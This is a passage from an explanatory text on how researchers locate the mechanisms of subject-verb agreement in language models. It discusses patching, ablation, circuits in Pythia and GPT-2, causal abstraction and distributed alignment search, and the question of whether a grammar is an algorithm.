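The usual experiment starts with a minimal pair, two openings that differ only in the number of the subject, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet". The researcher runs the model on both and records its internal states, then runs it on the first again with one component altered. In ablation, the researcher replaces the component's output with zero or with its average over many sentences. The average is often better because the component may never output zero in normal use. In patching, the researcher replaces the output with the same component's output on the other opening. Researchers also use patching, which is also called an interchange intervention, to test whether a network follows a particular algorithm.

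The effect needs a measure. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses the agreement gap, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verbs:

gap = ln( *p*(is) / *p*(are) )

The gap is positive when the model scores "is" higher than "are" and negative when it scores "are" higher. Here are invented numbers for one attention head.

| Run | *p*(is) | *p*(are) | Gap |
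|---|---|---|---|
| "The key to the cabinet" | 0.40 | 0.02 | +3.00 |
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 0.02 | 0.40 | −3.00 |
| "The key to the cabinet", head ablated | 0.16 | 0.04 | +1.39 |
| "The key to the cabinet", head patched from "keys" | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.69 |

Two scores summarise the results. Necessity is the share of the original gap that disappears when the researcher ablates the head:

necessity = (3.00 − 1.39) / 3.00 = 54%

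Sufficiency compares patching the head with changing the noun itself. Changing the noun moves the gap from +3.00 to −3.00, a distance of 6.00, and patching moves it from +3.00 to −0.69:

sufficiency = (3.00 + 0.69) / 6.00 = 62%

These percentages depend on the scale. *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues, 2021) uses the plain ratio of the wrong verb's probability to the right one's, without the logarithm. In the invented example, this ratio is 0.05 at first, 20 after the noun changes, and 2 after the patch. The paper defines the total effect as the relative change in the ratio when the noun changes, here 20/0.05 − 1 = 399, and the indirect effect as the relative change when only the component changes, here 2/0.05 − 1 = 39. The head that scored 62% on the logarithmic scale therefore accounts for about 10% of the effect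 on this one. Both figures are correct, so a claim that a head "explains 62% of agreement" means little without the scale.

The scores of separate components also do not have to add up to 100%. If two heads both carried the number of "key" and either was enough, ablating one would change nothing, so a researcher who tested heads one at a time would miss both.

Patching can also show whether a neuron acts through a certain head. The researcher patches the neuron twice, the second time holding the head at its original value. If the patch moves the gap by 0.5 the first time and by only 0.1 the second, then 0.4 of that 0.5 went through the head.

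Testing every neuron this way would take too long. Pythia-1b, a 2023 model with a billion parameters, has 16 layers with 8,192 neurons each, or 131,072 neurons at every word position. Patching each one on 400 sentence pairs would take more than 50 million runs. Researchers therefore start by estimating each neuron's effect. They calculate how fast the gap changes with a tiny change in the neuron and multiply this rate by the neuron's activity, which gives a score for every neuron from a single backward pass through the network. The estimate can be wrong where the network's response isn't proportional to the change in a neuron, so careful researchers use it only to choose candidates, which they then test with real interventions.

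### Number units in a recurrent network

The first networks studied this way were LSTMs, which read a sentence one word at a time and carry a memory forward. Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, trained some of them specifically to predict the number of the verb. These were wrong only 17% of the time even when four nouns of the opposite number came between subject and verb, but an LSTM trained just to predict words did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, used probes to locate number in an LSTM language model, and found that using the probes to adjust its states made it much better at choosing the correct verb form.

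Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, then looked for the units responsible for agreement. Their model, trained on Wikipedia, had two layers of 650 units. They set each unit to zero in turn and tested the network on sentences such as "The boy near the cars greets the guy". Two units stood out. Without unit 776, accuracy after openings like "The boys near the car" fell from 92.0% to 48.0%, about chance. Without unit 988, accuracy after openings like "The boy near the cars" fell from 87.2% to 54.2%. Unit 776 mattered only for plural subjects and unit 988 only for singular ones. Removing either unit had little effect in short sentences, where at most an adverb or two separated the subject from the verb.

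An LSTM unit can hold on to the subject's number because gates control its memory. At each word, the unit computes

new memory = *f* × old memory + *i* × new candidate

where *f* and *i* are numbers between 0 and 1. When *f* is near 1 and *i* is near 0, the unit keeps what it has and ignores the current word. The two number units store the subject's number when the subject arrives, hold it in this way while "near the cars" goes by, and release it just before the verb.

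How long the number units need to store the subject's number depends on the structure of the sentence, so Lakretz and colleagues looked for units whose activity tracked how deeply each word was embedded in that structure. One of them, unit 1150, stayed active from the subject to its verb, even when another verb came in between, and its activity dropped sharply afterwards. It had unusually strong connections to the two number units, which pushed their *f* toward 1 and their *i* toward 0. Lakretz and colleagues concluded that the network relies at least partly on genuine syntactic structure.

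The evidence for the number units is stronger than the evidence for unit 1150. Removing all the structure-tracking units together harmed agreement across an intervening noun. But when units were removed one at a time, only removing either of the two number units regularly reduced accuracy on the hard cases to chance. The claims about unit 1150's particular role are based on observations of its activity and connections, not on interventions.

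The network also had at least ten other units that encoded only the number of the last noun, which is helpful in short sentences but misleading in long ones. Lakretz and colleagues found that when the network chose the wrong verb, the two long-range units almost always still encoded the right number, and they suggested that the short-range units had interfered. This looks a good deal like a speaker who knows the rule but slips, though they had not tested whether interference caused the errors.

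### Neurons and directions in Transformers

Finlayson and colleagues applied the method to Transformers, mainly five sizes of GPT-2 with 6 to 48 layers and up to about 1.5 billion parameters. They used 300 prompts for each of six sentence structures and measured the effect of patching one neuron at a time. For sentences without intervening words, the total effect of changing the noun was between 1,000 and 5,000, which is a very strong preference for the right verb on their scale.

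Which neurons mattered most depended on whether anything separated the subject from the verb. In "The athlete confuses", the effects of the most influential neurons grew steadily toward the top of the network. In "The mother behind the cars approves", they peaked at the bottom and again in the upper-middle layers, then fell to zero. Even a single adverb between subject and verb produced the second pattern. Finlayson and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 has two mechanisms for agreement. They found the same division in Transformer-XL, but not in XLNet, which is trained on sentences with their words in many different orders.

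Two mechanisms would make it harder to argue that the network contains the linguist's rule, which is the same whether or not other words separate the subject from the verb. But some difference is to be expected, because GPT-2 predicts each word at the position of the word before it. When the subject is right before the verb, its number is already available at that position. When other words come between them, the network has to move that information there. The two patterns may therefore belong to one mechanism that sometimes needs an extra step. Patching neurons one at a time can't settle this, because it shows which neurons have large effects but not how they are connected. Finlayson and colleagues also intervened on attention heads, the obvious candidates for moving the information, but found no consistent pattern.

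Other researchers looked for directions instead of special neurons. In the made-up network of the first section, "key" was (2, 1) and "keys" was (1, 2), and the second value minus the first gave grammatical number. Removing this difference turns both states into (1.5, 1.5), which erases grammatical number but preserves the noun, because the sum is still 3. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, did this to BERT, a 12-layer model from 2018 with about 110 million parameters. BERT reads a whole sentence at once and fills in a missing word, here the verb. Lasri and colleagues trained a probe to find a direction that encodes number, removed that direction, and repeated this until no probe of this kind could find number.

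Erasing number at the subject's position made BERT worse at choosing the verb only in the first eight layers, while erasing it at the verb's position did harm only after the ninth. Evidently, the information has moved from the subject to the verb by then. Nouns and verbs encode number in different directions, since removing the verb's number direction from a noun did no damage. Most of the information reached the verb indirectly, through other words. Blocking the verb's position from attending directly to the subject across a range of layers lowered accuracy by about 10%, but blocking every word from attending to the subject lowered it by up to 40%. Blocking attention in just one layer had almost no effect, as one would expect if the information could take several routes through the network.

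Erasing number shows that the network needs it, but a damaged network might fail for other reasons. Reversing number is a stronger test, because the network should then confidently choose the wrong verb. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, tried this on BERT with sentences like "The author that the teachers admire is happy". BERT chose the right verb 91.7% of the time before the intervention, and the wrong verb 84.6% of the time after they reversed number at every word position in the eighth layer. The result was similar in 25 copies of BERT trained from different starting points. The intervention was also selective, since applying it to words other than nouns and verbs didn't make BERT any worse at predicting them, whereas changing the same number of randomly chosen directions made it far worse.

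In the made-up network, a factor of 2 mirrors the state, turning (2, 1) into (1, 2), the ordinary state for "keys". Hao and Linzen report their main results for a factor of 5, which had the largest effect. That factor would turn (2, 1) into (−0.5, 3.5), which is four times as plural as the state for any real plural noun. Smaller factors had weaker effects of the same kind, so the direction does control the verb. But the 84.6% figure measures BERT's response to an exaggerated plural, and its response to an ordinary one was weaker.

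Hao and Linzen also found that BERT doesn't always depend on the subject. In "The author that the teachers admire is happy", only "author" shows that the missing verb should be singular, and reversing number at "author" alone brought accuracy close to zero in the first seven sets of states (the input and layers 1 to 6). In "The author that admires the teachers is happy", the verb "admires" is also singular, and reversing number at "author", or at both words, had no effect. BERT must therefore have copied the information elsewhere. A linguist would say that both verbs agree with "author", but BERT seems to use information about number wherever it is available, which yields the right verb without treating the subject as special.

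### Circuits

None of these experiments traces the full route from the noun to the verb. A circuit, a small set of components that carries out the task, is supposed to do so. Researchers test a circuit by ablating everything else. The standard score, faithfulness, is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains, and a faithful circuit scores close to 1. Researchers also ablate the circuit and leave the rest alone, after which little of the preference should remain.

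In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) built circuits for agreement in Pythia-70M, a model with only 70 million parameters. They thought single neurons were too hard to interpret, so they trained sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite each hidden state as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Fewer than 100 features and error terms, which hold what the features leave out, accounted for most of the model's preference for the right verb, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half of it.

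The researchers could also describe what many of the features did. In sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", some detected the number of the main subject, some detected the start of a phrase or clause attached to it, and others promoted singular or plural verbs. The features that detected where these phrases and clauses start responded to structure, much as unit 1150 does in the LSTM. To keep the labelling manageable, however, they used a circuit of only 86 nodes, with a faithfulness of 0.21, so the part of the mechanism they could describe in words covers about a fifth of the behaviour.

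Features later lost their advantage over neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) pointed out that earlier work had measured neurons too late, after the network had mixed their outputs together. Measuring them just before this step made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better way of estimating each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with features. In Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2024, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores on the sentences that Marks and colleagues had used. Two ways of dividing up a network can therefore give circuits that are about equally small and faithful. This supports Williams and colleagues, although the best explanation might still be one that both circuits approximate.

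*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026) describes the most detailed circuit for agreement so far, made up of one attention head and 18 neurons in Pythia-1b. Ten of the neurons act at the subject's position, where they are active for plural nouns and nearly inactive for singular ones. The head carries the subject's number to the position just before the verb, and almost all of its effect lies along one direction out of 256. The other eight neurons then adjust the probabilities of the verbs at that position. Three favour the right verb and five favour the wrong one, so ablating those five widens the gap between the right and wrong verbs by about a quarter.

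On 192 test pairs, the model's average gap was 3.48, making the right verb about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. Ablating the circuit reduced the gap to 0.76, a necessity of 78%. Patching the circuit from the other sentence changed the gap to −2.29, making the wrong verb about ten times as likely as the right one, a sufficiency of 83%. The researchers had found the circuit using only 16 subject nouns and three pairs of verb forms, but the circuit did equally well with 13 new nouns and 36 new pairs of verbs, and almost as well on real sentences from Wikipedia.

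The circuit did much worse when the researchers added an adverb, as in "The guard near the doctors often". Sufficiency fell to 42%, and after patching the model still preferred the verb that agreed with the original subject. Yet the model handled these sentences well without any intervention, so some other part of the network must contribute much to agreement here, perhaps neurons that take over when the word before the verb isn't a noun. The linguist's rule needs no exception for adverbs. The researchers say the circuit isn't the complete mechanism. They put it together partly by hand, and they left out the first layer's neurons because ablating them damaged the model too broadly, though those neurons may create the representation of number.

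They also followed the model through its training, using copies that Pythia's developers saved along the way and published. Pythia-1b had learned agreement by step 2,000 of 143,000, when it got 99.0% of the pairs right. At that point two heads in the last layer carried most of the information. By step 18,000 a head two layers earlier had become the most important, and it remained so until the end. Meanwhile, the number of neurons at the subject's position needed to reach 50% on both scores fell from about 555 to about 31. The behaviour hardly changed, so it seems more natural to say that the model kept one ability and changed how it carried it out, as Marr's distinction between levels allows. Anyone who identifies the model's competence with its circuit would have to say instead that it replaced one competence with another.

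All the models in these experiments are small next to the leading systems of late 2026, and most are several years old. Finlayson and colleagues found that larger versions of GPT-2 spread agreement over more neurons and layers, so the neat circuit in Pythia-1b may not be typical of bigger models. The result for Llama 3.1 8B is encouraging, but it comes from four simple sentence templates. Researchers also tend to study cases where the model succeeds. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, for instance, keeps only the prompts on which the model produces the right verb form, so its circuits can't show what goes wrong when a model fails. The paper accordingly limits its claims to successful conjugation.

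### How the network finds the subject

The agreement rule has two parts. The verb takes the number of a certain noun phrase, and that phrase is the subject. The Pythia-1b circuit explains the first part quite well, since it shows how the number of "guard" gets to the verb and which neurons then act on it. It explains much less about why the number comes from "guard" rather than "doctors".

The tests on neurons at the subject's position don't show how the model picks out the subject. The researchers tested what these neurons respond to with 447 pairs of singular and plural nouns, each preceded only by "The". This can't distinguish a neuron that detects plural subjects from one that detects any plural noun. If the neurons respond to any plural noun, then the attention head must select the subject by attending to "guard" more than to "doctors". The researchers also patched what the head takes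 from each word separately. Patching the subject had the largest effect, the preposition had about half as much, and "doctors" had almost none. The head therefore gets the number of "guard" mainly from "guard" itself, but this doesn't explain what makes it attend there. The model still prefers the plural verb after "At the office, the guards near the doctor", so it isn't simply using the number of the first noun.

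The words a head attends to are only weak evidence of whether it handles agreement. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) sorts the heads in its circuit by their attention patterns. Some attend strongly to the subject, while others spread their attention over all the earlier words or attend mainly to their own position, whether the subject is singular or plural. The study describes this grouping as inconclusive. A head may also attend to the subject too late to help choose the verb. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) examines four heads in the smallest standard GPT-2 that attend from verbs back to their subjects. Because the model reads from left to right, they do this only once the verb is there. They can at most affect what follows, so the study uses sentences like "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" suits the flower and "made" suits the bed.

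A better experiment would keep the number of every noun the same and intervene on whatever marks one of them as the subject. If the researcher could make the network treat "doctors" as the subject in "The guard near the doctors", the verb should become plural even though neither noun's number has changed. The boundary features in Pythia-70M and unit 1150 in the LSTM are plausible places to start. Unless such an intervention succeeds, the circuits show that these networks carry a noun's number to the verb, but not whether they pick out that noun using anything like the linguist's notion of a subject.

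## From a circuit to an algorithm

Pythia-1b kept choosing the right verbs during training while the attention heads and neurons responsible changed. An LSTM has no attention heads, but it can also make a verb agree with a distant subject. Both networks might be described as storing the subject's number, keeping it until the verb, and then choosing the matching form. This description is an algorithm, a procedure that many different mechanisms could carry out. It looks far more like something a linguist would propose than a list of neurons does.

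In a 2026 commentary on Futrell and Mahowald's article, the philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that interpretability and linguistics should meet at the level of algorithms. Futrell and Mahowald defend grammatical structure as a real pattern in Dennett's sense, meaning that a description in grammatical terms compresses and predicts a system's behaviour much better than any lower-level description. Millière agrees but thinks this standard is too weak, because many statistical regularities would meet it. For example, "the verb agrees with the first noun" is true of many English sentences.

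Millière says a circuit gives a mechanism sketch, a term from the philosophers Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver for an account of how a system's components interact that leaves out many details. Researchers can predict a good deal about Pythia-1b from its sketch, but the sketch doesn't apply to an LSTM. According to Millière, linguistic theories are traditionally hypotheses about algorithms, because a grammar specifies how to build and transform structured representations as well as which strings are allowed. Researchers can then ask whether a model has converged on the linguist's algorithm or on a different one with similar results. Millière thinks either answer would be useful. Convergence on the linguist's algorithm would support it as a robust solution to a hard problem, while finding a different algorithm might make linguists reconsider what people do.

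This argument works only if there is a test for whether a network carries out a given algorithm, and if grammars are algorithms. The test is well developed, but the claim about grammars is more doubtful.

### When a network implements an algorithm

The test comes from a theory called causal abstraction. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses the theory to define what it takes for any system, such as a brain or a neural network, to implement a computation.

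A causal model is a set of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function that computes its value from the values of other variables. Running the model means setting the inputs and computing the remaining variables from them. Intervening on a variable means replacing its function, most simply with a fixed value, and running the model again.

We can write a rule of agreement as a causal model with four variables: the subject's number, the number of the noun nearest the verb, a stored number, and the verb. The stored number equals the subject's number if the rule is "agree with the subject", and the nearest noun's number if the rule is "agree with the nearest noun". Under both rules, the verb is "is" when the stored number is singular and "are" when it is plural.

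The network is a causal model too, with a vast number of variables. To compare it with the algorithm, we need a function τ that translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a function ω that translates interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. These form an exact transformation if, for every intervention *i* that ω covers,

τ( Run( *L*<sub>*i*</sub> ) ) = Run( *H*<sub>ω(*i*)</sub> )

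Here *L* is the low-level model (the network) and *H* is the high-level one (the algorithm). On the left, we intervene on the network, run it and translate the result. On the right, we translate the intervention, make it in the algorithm and run the algorithm. The two results must always be the same.

In the made-up network from earlier, "key" had the state (2, 1) and "keys" had (1, 2). Suppose this network outputs "are" whenever the second number in the subject's state is larger than the first, and let τ subtract the first number from the second and translate −1 as "singular" and +1 as "plural". If we replace (2, 1) with (1, 2), the network outputs "are". The corresponding intervention on the algorithm sets the stored grammatical number to plural, which also gives "are".

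The simplest way to construct τ is to give each variable of the algorithm its own group of network units and a rule that turns the group's values into a value of the variable. Any units left over are ignored. If this produces an exact transformation, the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a network that takes two pairs of objects as input and outputs whether both pairs show the same relation, sameness or difference. If the first pair is *x* and *y*, one unit computes *x* − *y* and another computes *y* − *x*, with any negative result set to zero. Both units are zero if the objects match, and only one is zero if they don't, so together they represent the variable "the first pair match". Four units in the next layer don't correspond to any variable, so τ ignores them.

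In trained networks, a variable seldom has its own group of units. In the made-up network, for example, the same two units carry both the number and the identity of the noun. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore allow us to redescribe the network's states in new coordinates before grouping them, as long as no information is lost. If the new coordinates are the difference (second minus first) and the sum, (2, 1) becomes (−1, 3), where −1 gives the number and 3 gives the noun. They say a network implements an algorithm if the algorithm is a constructive abstraction of some permitted redescription of the network. This definition depends heavily on which redescriptions are permitted, because without restrictions almost any network would implement almost any algorithm.

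### Two rules of agreement

Researchers can't try every intervention, so they sample them with interchange interventions, the patching described earlier. The base is the sentence the network is processing, and the source is the sentence that supplies the replacement state. Suppose the base is "The key to the cabinets", the source is "The keys to the cabinet", and we swap the state we think holds the stored number.

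| Rule | Verb before the swap | Stored number in the source | Verb after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agree with the subject | is | plural | are |
| Agree with the nearest noun | are | singular | is |

The two rules already disagree about the base sentence, so a network that always prefers "is" there isn't simply following the nearest-noun rule. But real networks are less consistent. The LSTM that Lakretz and colleagues studied had some units that tracked the last noun and others that tracked the subject. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* reports that language models take longer in training to reach their best performance when a misleading noun comes before the verb. It therefore helps to score how well each rule fits.

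The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the algorithm's under the corresponding intervention. Suppose we make 400 swaps, always into base sentences like "The key to the cabinets", and get these results.

| Source (100 swaps each) | Subject rule | Nearest-noun rule | Network gives "is" | Network gives "are" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
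| The keys to the cabinet | are | is | 10 | 90 |
| The keys to the cabinets | are | are | 6 | 94 |
| The key to the cabinet | is | is | 98 | 2 |
| The door to the cupboards | is | are | 94 | 6 |

subject rule: (90 + 94 + 98 + 94) / 400 = 94%

nearest-noun rule: (10 + 94 + 98 + 6) / 400 = 52%

The second score is less impressive than it looks. If we had swapped a state that has nothing to do with agreement, in a network that always gives "is" for the base sentence, the verb would never change and both rules would score 50%. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) deals with this by counting only the swaps that should change the output. For the subject rule, these are the 200 swaps with a plural subject in the source. Of these, 184 gave "are", so the rule scores 92%, whereas an irrelevant state would score zero.

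Accuracy of this kind generalises ordinary accuracy. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the two are equal if the base and the source are always the same sentence, because swapping a state for itself changes nothing.

Interchange also has the advantage of using only values that the network reaches by itself on some sentence. Forcing a state to some other value can mislead. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found a feature in Pythia-70M that strongly promotes plural verbs when turned up at the end of openings such as "The man that the dog bites". When the model runs normally, however, the feature follows the number of "dog", and the model doesn't use it to make the next verb agree with "man". They concluded that they also had to check how a feature behaves without intervention.

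Real networks can score very well on this test. *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024) trained small models on altered versions of English in which a separate marker shows the verb's number. The marker came right after the verb in one version and several words later in others. The base and source openings differed only in the subject's number. The model trained on the first version reached nearly 100% by about 1,500 training steps. The other models were slower but developed the same solution, passing the subject's number through the states at the relevant positions. A test of the stored number therefore doesn't show that the models had learned different grammars, at least for where the marker goes.

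A high score also means less when the swapped state is close to the output. The last state before the prediction contains everything that determines the verb, so swapping the whole state reproduces the source sentence's verb, whatever procedure led up to it. This limits what we can conclude from *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores*, which found a single direction controlling agreement in each of six models. In one example, flipping the state along this direction after "The key next to the cabinets" reduced the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Positions along the direction also correlated between models from different families, at 0.62 to 0.94. These results don't show that all six models run the same algorithm. The direction has its greatest effect in late layers, and the study chose it for its influence on the verb, so a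 network that made the verb agree with the nearest noun would also have such a direction.

### Searching for the right direction

In the made-up network, we could see that the difference between the two values carried grammatical number. A real network's state has hundreds or thousands of values, and nobody knows in advance which direction to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search, a method for finding that direction.

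The researcher chooses a layer, a word position and the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy. The computer starts with an arbitrary rotation of the state space. For each pair of sentences, it rotates the base and source states, copies the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the network's output with the algorithm's output under the same swap, and adjusts the rotation slightly to bring the two closer. The network's weights never change. After many rounds, the chosen coordinates identify the part of the state that functions most like the variable.

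When the variable occupies a single direction, we can write the swap in one line, following *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026), which uses the method on syntax in several languages:

new state = *b* + (*s*·*a* − *b*·*a*) *a*

Here *b* is the base state, *s* is the source state, and *a* is a vector of length 1 along the direction. The product *s*·*a* measures how far the source state extends in that direction. In the made-up network, *a* is (−1, 1)/√2. Take "key" as the base, with state (2, 1), and "cabinets" as the source, with state (3, 4). Then *b*·*a* is −1/√2 and *s*·*a* is 1/√2, so the formula adds (−1, 1) to the base and gives (1, 2). This is the state for "keys", so the swap has transferred the plural from "cabinets" but not the rest of its meaning.

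Without the rotation, we might wrongly reject an algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues show this with a tiny network that computes "and", giving a positive output only if both inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it adds the units together and subtracts 1.8. On the input (0, 1), the units are −0.34 and 0.94, and the output is −1.2, which is correctly negative. We then replace the first unit's value with 0.60, its value on the input (1, 1). If this unit stood for the first input, the output should now be positive, because both inputs would be 1. But the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which is still negative. If we undo the rotation before swapping, every swap gives the correct output.

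The search is biased because the algorithm under test supplies the answers that guide it. Researchers therefore have to test the result on new sentences and compare it with how well the same search does on arbitrary tasks. *CausalGym* (2024), which presents a set of linguistic tests for such methods, found that distributed alignment search performed impressively, and added control tasks to make the comparison with other methods fairer.

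### Algorithms that always choose the same verb

The subject rule and the nearest-noun rule sometimes produce different verbs, so we can largely tell them apart without looking inside the network. Swaps are most useful when two algorithms always produce the same output.

Suppose one network stores the subject's number when it reaches the subject and uses this number at the verb. Another stores which noun is the subject and looks up that noun's number just before the verb. The two networks choose the same verb in every sentence. Let the base be "The key to the cabinets" and the source be "Beside the keys, the cabinet", whose subject is its second noun. Without intervention, both networks choose "is" after either opening. If we copy each network's stored item from the source into the base, the first network receives "singular" and still chooses "is". The second receives "the second noun", which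 is "cabinets" in the base, so it chooses "are".

Solinsky and Pakhomov's starting hypothesis about Pythia-70M resembles the second network. They supposed that in "The man I saw yesterday", the states at "man" and "yesterday" both carry a mark for the subject relation, and that this match leads an attention head to copy the number from "man". Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) also changed structure rather than number, in an experiment that Millière describes in an earlier handbook chapter. They altered BERT's encoding of whether words were inside or outside a relative clause, and the model's choice of verb changed as English grammar would require. This is good evidence that BERT uses clause structure to choose the verb, but it doesn't establish which of the two algorithms BERT follows, because clause structure could affect either one.

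Geiger, Wu and colleagues compared three algorithms in this way, all of which perfectly solve the task with two pairs of objects. The first works out the relation in both pairs before comparing them, the second works out only the relation in the first pair, and the third remembers only the first object, leaving everything else to the final step. In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the best rotations scored 1.00, 0.90 and 0.52 respectively, where 0.50 is chance. These are scores on the examples used to find the rotations, but the gap between the best and the worst is large. In a larger network, the first two algorithms tied at 0.99. Both can score well because any network that works out both relations also works out the first.

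Their other experiment gives a reason for caution. They tested BERT on pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car", and looked for a variable that recorded whether the first word entails the second. They found one with a perfect score, but they could split that part of the state into separate representations of the two words, with scores of up to 0.98. BERT had stored the two words, from which the relation could be worked out, rather than the relation itself. In the network that compared objects, the same check scored only about 0.50, so that network did seem to represent the relation.

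Similarly, with agreement, a state that seems to represent "the subject is plural" might instead contain the whole word "keys", from which later layers work out the number. Swapping the word would change the verb just as swapping the number would. To rule this out, researchers have to look for a smaller part of the state that they can swap to change the number without changing the noun.

### Is a grammar an algorithm?

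Many generative linguists would reject Millière's premise that linguistic theories are hypotheses about algorithms. Chomsky denied that derivations describe the steps of producing a sentence, and Marr placed Chomsky's theory above the level of algorithms. In the handbook chapter, Millière attributes to Chomsky the view that using language must involve manipulating structures algorithmically according to unconscious rules. That may well be right about language use, but Chomsky assigns language use to the theory of performance.

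For these linguists, the rules of a grammar define the structure of a sentence. They are easy to take for a procedure because they build phrases and, in some theories, move them. The same is true of the textbook definition of addition, *a* + 0 = *a* and *a* + (*b* + 1) = (*a* + *b*) + 1. One could use it as a procedure and get from 7 to 12 in five steps of one. But it also defines what Marr's cash register computes, even though the register carries digits and never counts up by ones.

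The theory of causal abstraction supports them here. Geiger, Harding and Icard write that recursive functions, the formal family that includes this definition of addition, describe a computation only by its inputs and outputs, and aren't computational models in the sense the theory requires. A network can't implement a grammar understood in this way until someone turns the grammar into a causal model by deciding what the variables are and which depend on which. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues likewise place the explanations they seek at Marr's algorithmic level.

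How a successful swap bears on grammar therefore depends on what a grammar is. If a grammar is a procedure, as Millière holds, a high score for its variables is direct evidence that the network follows it. But the rule that a verb agrees with its subject doesn't specify whether the subject's number is stored or looked up later, so even on this view the linguist must add this detail before running the test.

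If a grammar is a theory of what is computed, both algorithms satisfy it equally well. Millière's suggestion that divergence might lead us to reconsider the human case is then much weaker, because finding an unexpected algorithm wouldn't count against the grammar. The test can still support predictions about sentences that nobody has tried. Geiger, Harding and Icard think that supporting such predictions is what makes an algorithm explanatory. If a child solves the task with shapes and faces by comparing relations, we should expect the child to solve it with arrows too. They cite Jing Huang and colleagues (2025), who found that locating a model's causal variables helped predict its answers to unfamiliar versions of a task. But such predictions have limits, as the Pythia-1b circuit's trouble with adverbs shows.

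Chomsky's position lies between these two, since he also thought that speakers have internalised a grammar and that language use draws on it. This reading sets much the same standard as Peacocke's level 1.5. A model could meet it by storing the subject's number or by looking it up, but not by matching the verb to the nearest noun.

On this reading, causal findings can be evidence in a dispute that sentences alone can't settle. Some linguists treat singular and plural as two values of one feature. Others favor a privative analysis, in which only the plural is marked and a singular noun lacks the mark. Both analyses predict the same English sentences. Interchange can't distinguish them either, since swapping in a singular value should have the same effect as removing a plural mark. Erasing can distinguish them, because the predictions differ. If singular is a value, erasing it from "key" should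 leave the verb's number undetermined. If the privative analysis is right, there is nothing to erase, and the verb should stay singular.

Solinsky and Pakhomov found that removing plural features from plural subjects in Pythia-70M made the model produce singular verbs, and adding them to singular subjects made it produce plural verbs. The corresponding singular features had less effect. Results were similar in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.1-8b, and Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that these models use a privative representation of number, in which singular is the absence of plural. The neurons in Pythia-1b that are active for plural nouns and nearly silent for singular ones fit this account well. The LSTM doesn't, because one of its two number units mattered only for singular subjects. This difference doesn't matter if a grammar is a theory of what is computed, but if it is a theory of what the system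 knows, the two kinds of network may know slightly different grammars of the same language.

### Parsers as the missing link

A parser could supply the steps that a grammar leaves out. Suppose a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, and a noun phrase consists of a determiner, a noun and perhaps a prepositional phrase. A bottom-up parser builds each phrase once its parts are complete, and connects the subject to the verb phrase only when it has both. A predictive parser starts with the rule for a sentence, so at "The" it opens a noun phrase as the subject and records that a verb phrase must follow. Both parsers use the same rules and arrive at the same structure, but after "The key to the cabinets", only the predictive parser has identified the subject.

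This difference matters because a language model has to choose between "is" and "are" before it has seen a verb. A purely bottom-up parser would recognise the subject too late to help. If a model parses at all, it must do so at least partly by prediction, and we can look for the states that a predictive parser would need. Unit 1150 in the LSTM is a promising candidate, because it stays active from the subject to its verb and so could record that a verb is still due.

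A grammar combined with a parser has definite variables in a definite order, so interchange interventions can test it. Millière allows for this approach, since he says that psycholinguists propose algorithms for using grammatical structures in parsing, prediction and retrieval. His argument works better if linguists propose the categories and relations that the network should represent, and psycholinguists propose when it should compute them.

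The drawback is that a failed test doesn't show whether the grammar or the parser was wrong. A linguist can keep the grammar and try another parser, much as linguists could keep transformations after the derivational theory of complexity failed. To favour one grammar over its rivals, researchers would have to show that parsers based on it fit the network better than equally simple parsers based on the others. Subject-verb agreement is unlikely to provide such a result, because nearly every grammar of English makes the verb's form depend on the subject.

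## How strict the match between network and algorithm must be

A network can pass an interchange test for an algorithm that it doesn't follow. The test relies on an alignment map, which translates the network's states into the algorithm's variables. Researchers choose the map or have a computer search for it, and a complicated enough map can make almost any algorithm fit the network. Philosophers discussed this problem decades before researchers ran such tests on language models.

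### The triviality argument

In the 1960s the philosopher Hilary Putnam and others held that a physical system carries out a computation if its states map onto the computation's states so that changes in the system follow the computation's steps. In 1988 Putnam argued against this view, on the grounds that physical systems meet this condition far too easily. John Searle made a similar argument in 1992.

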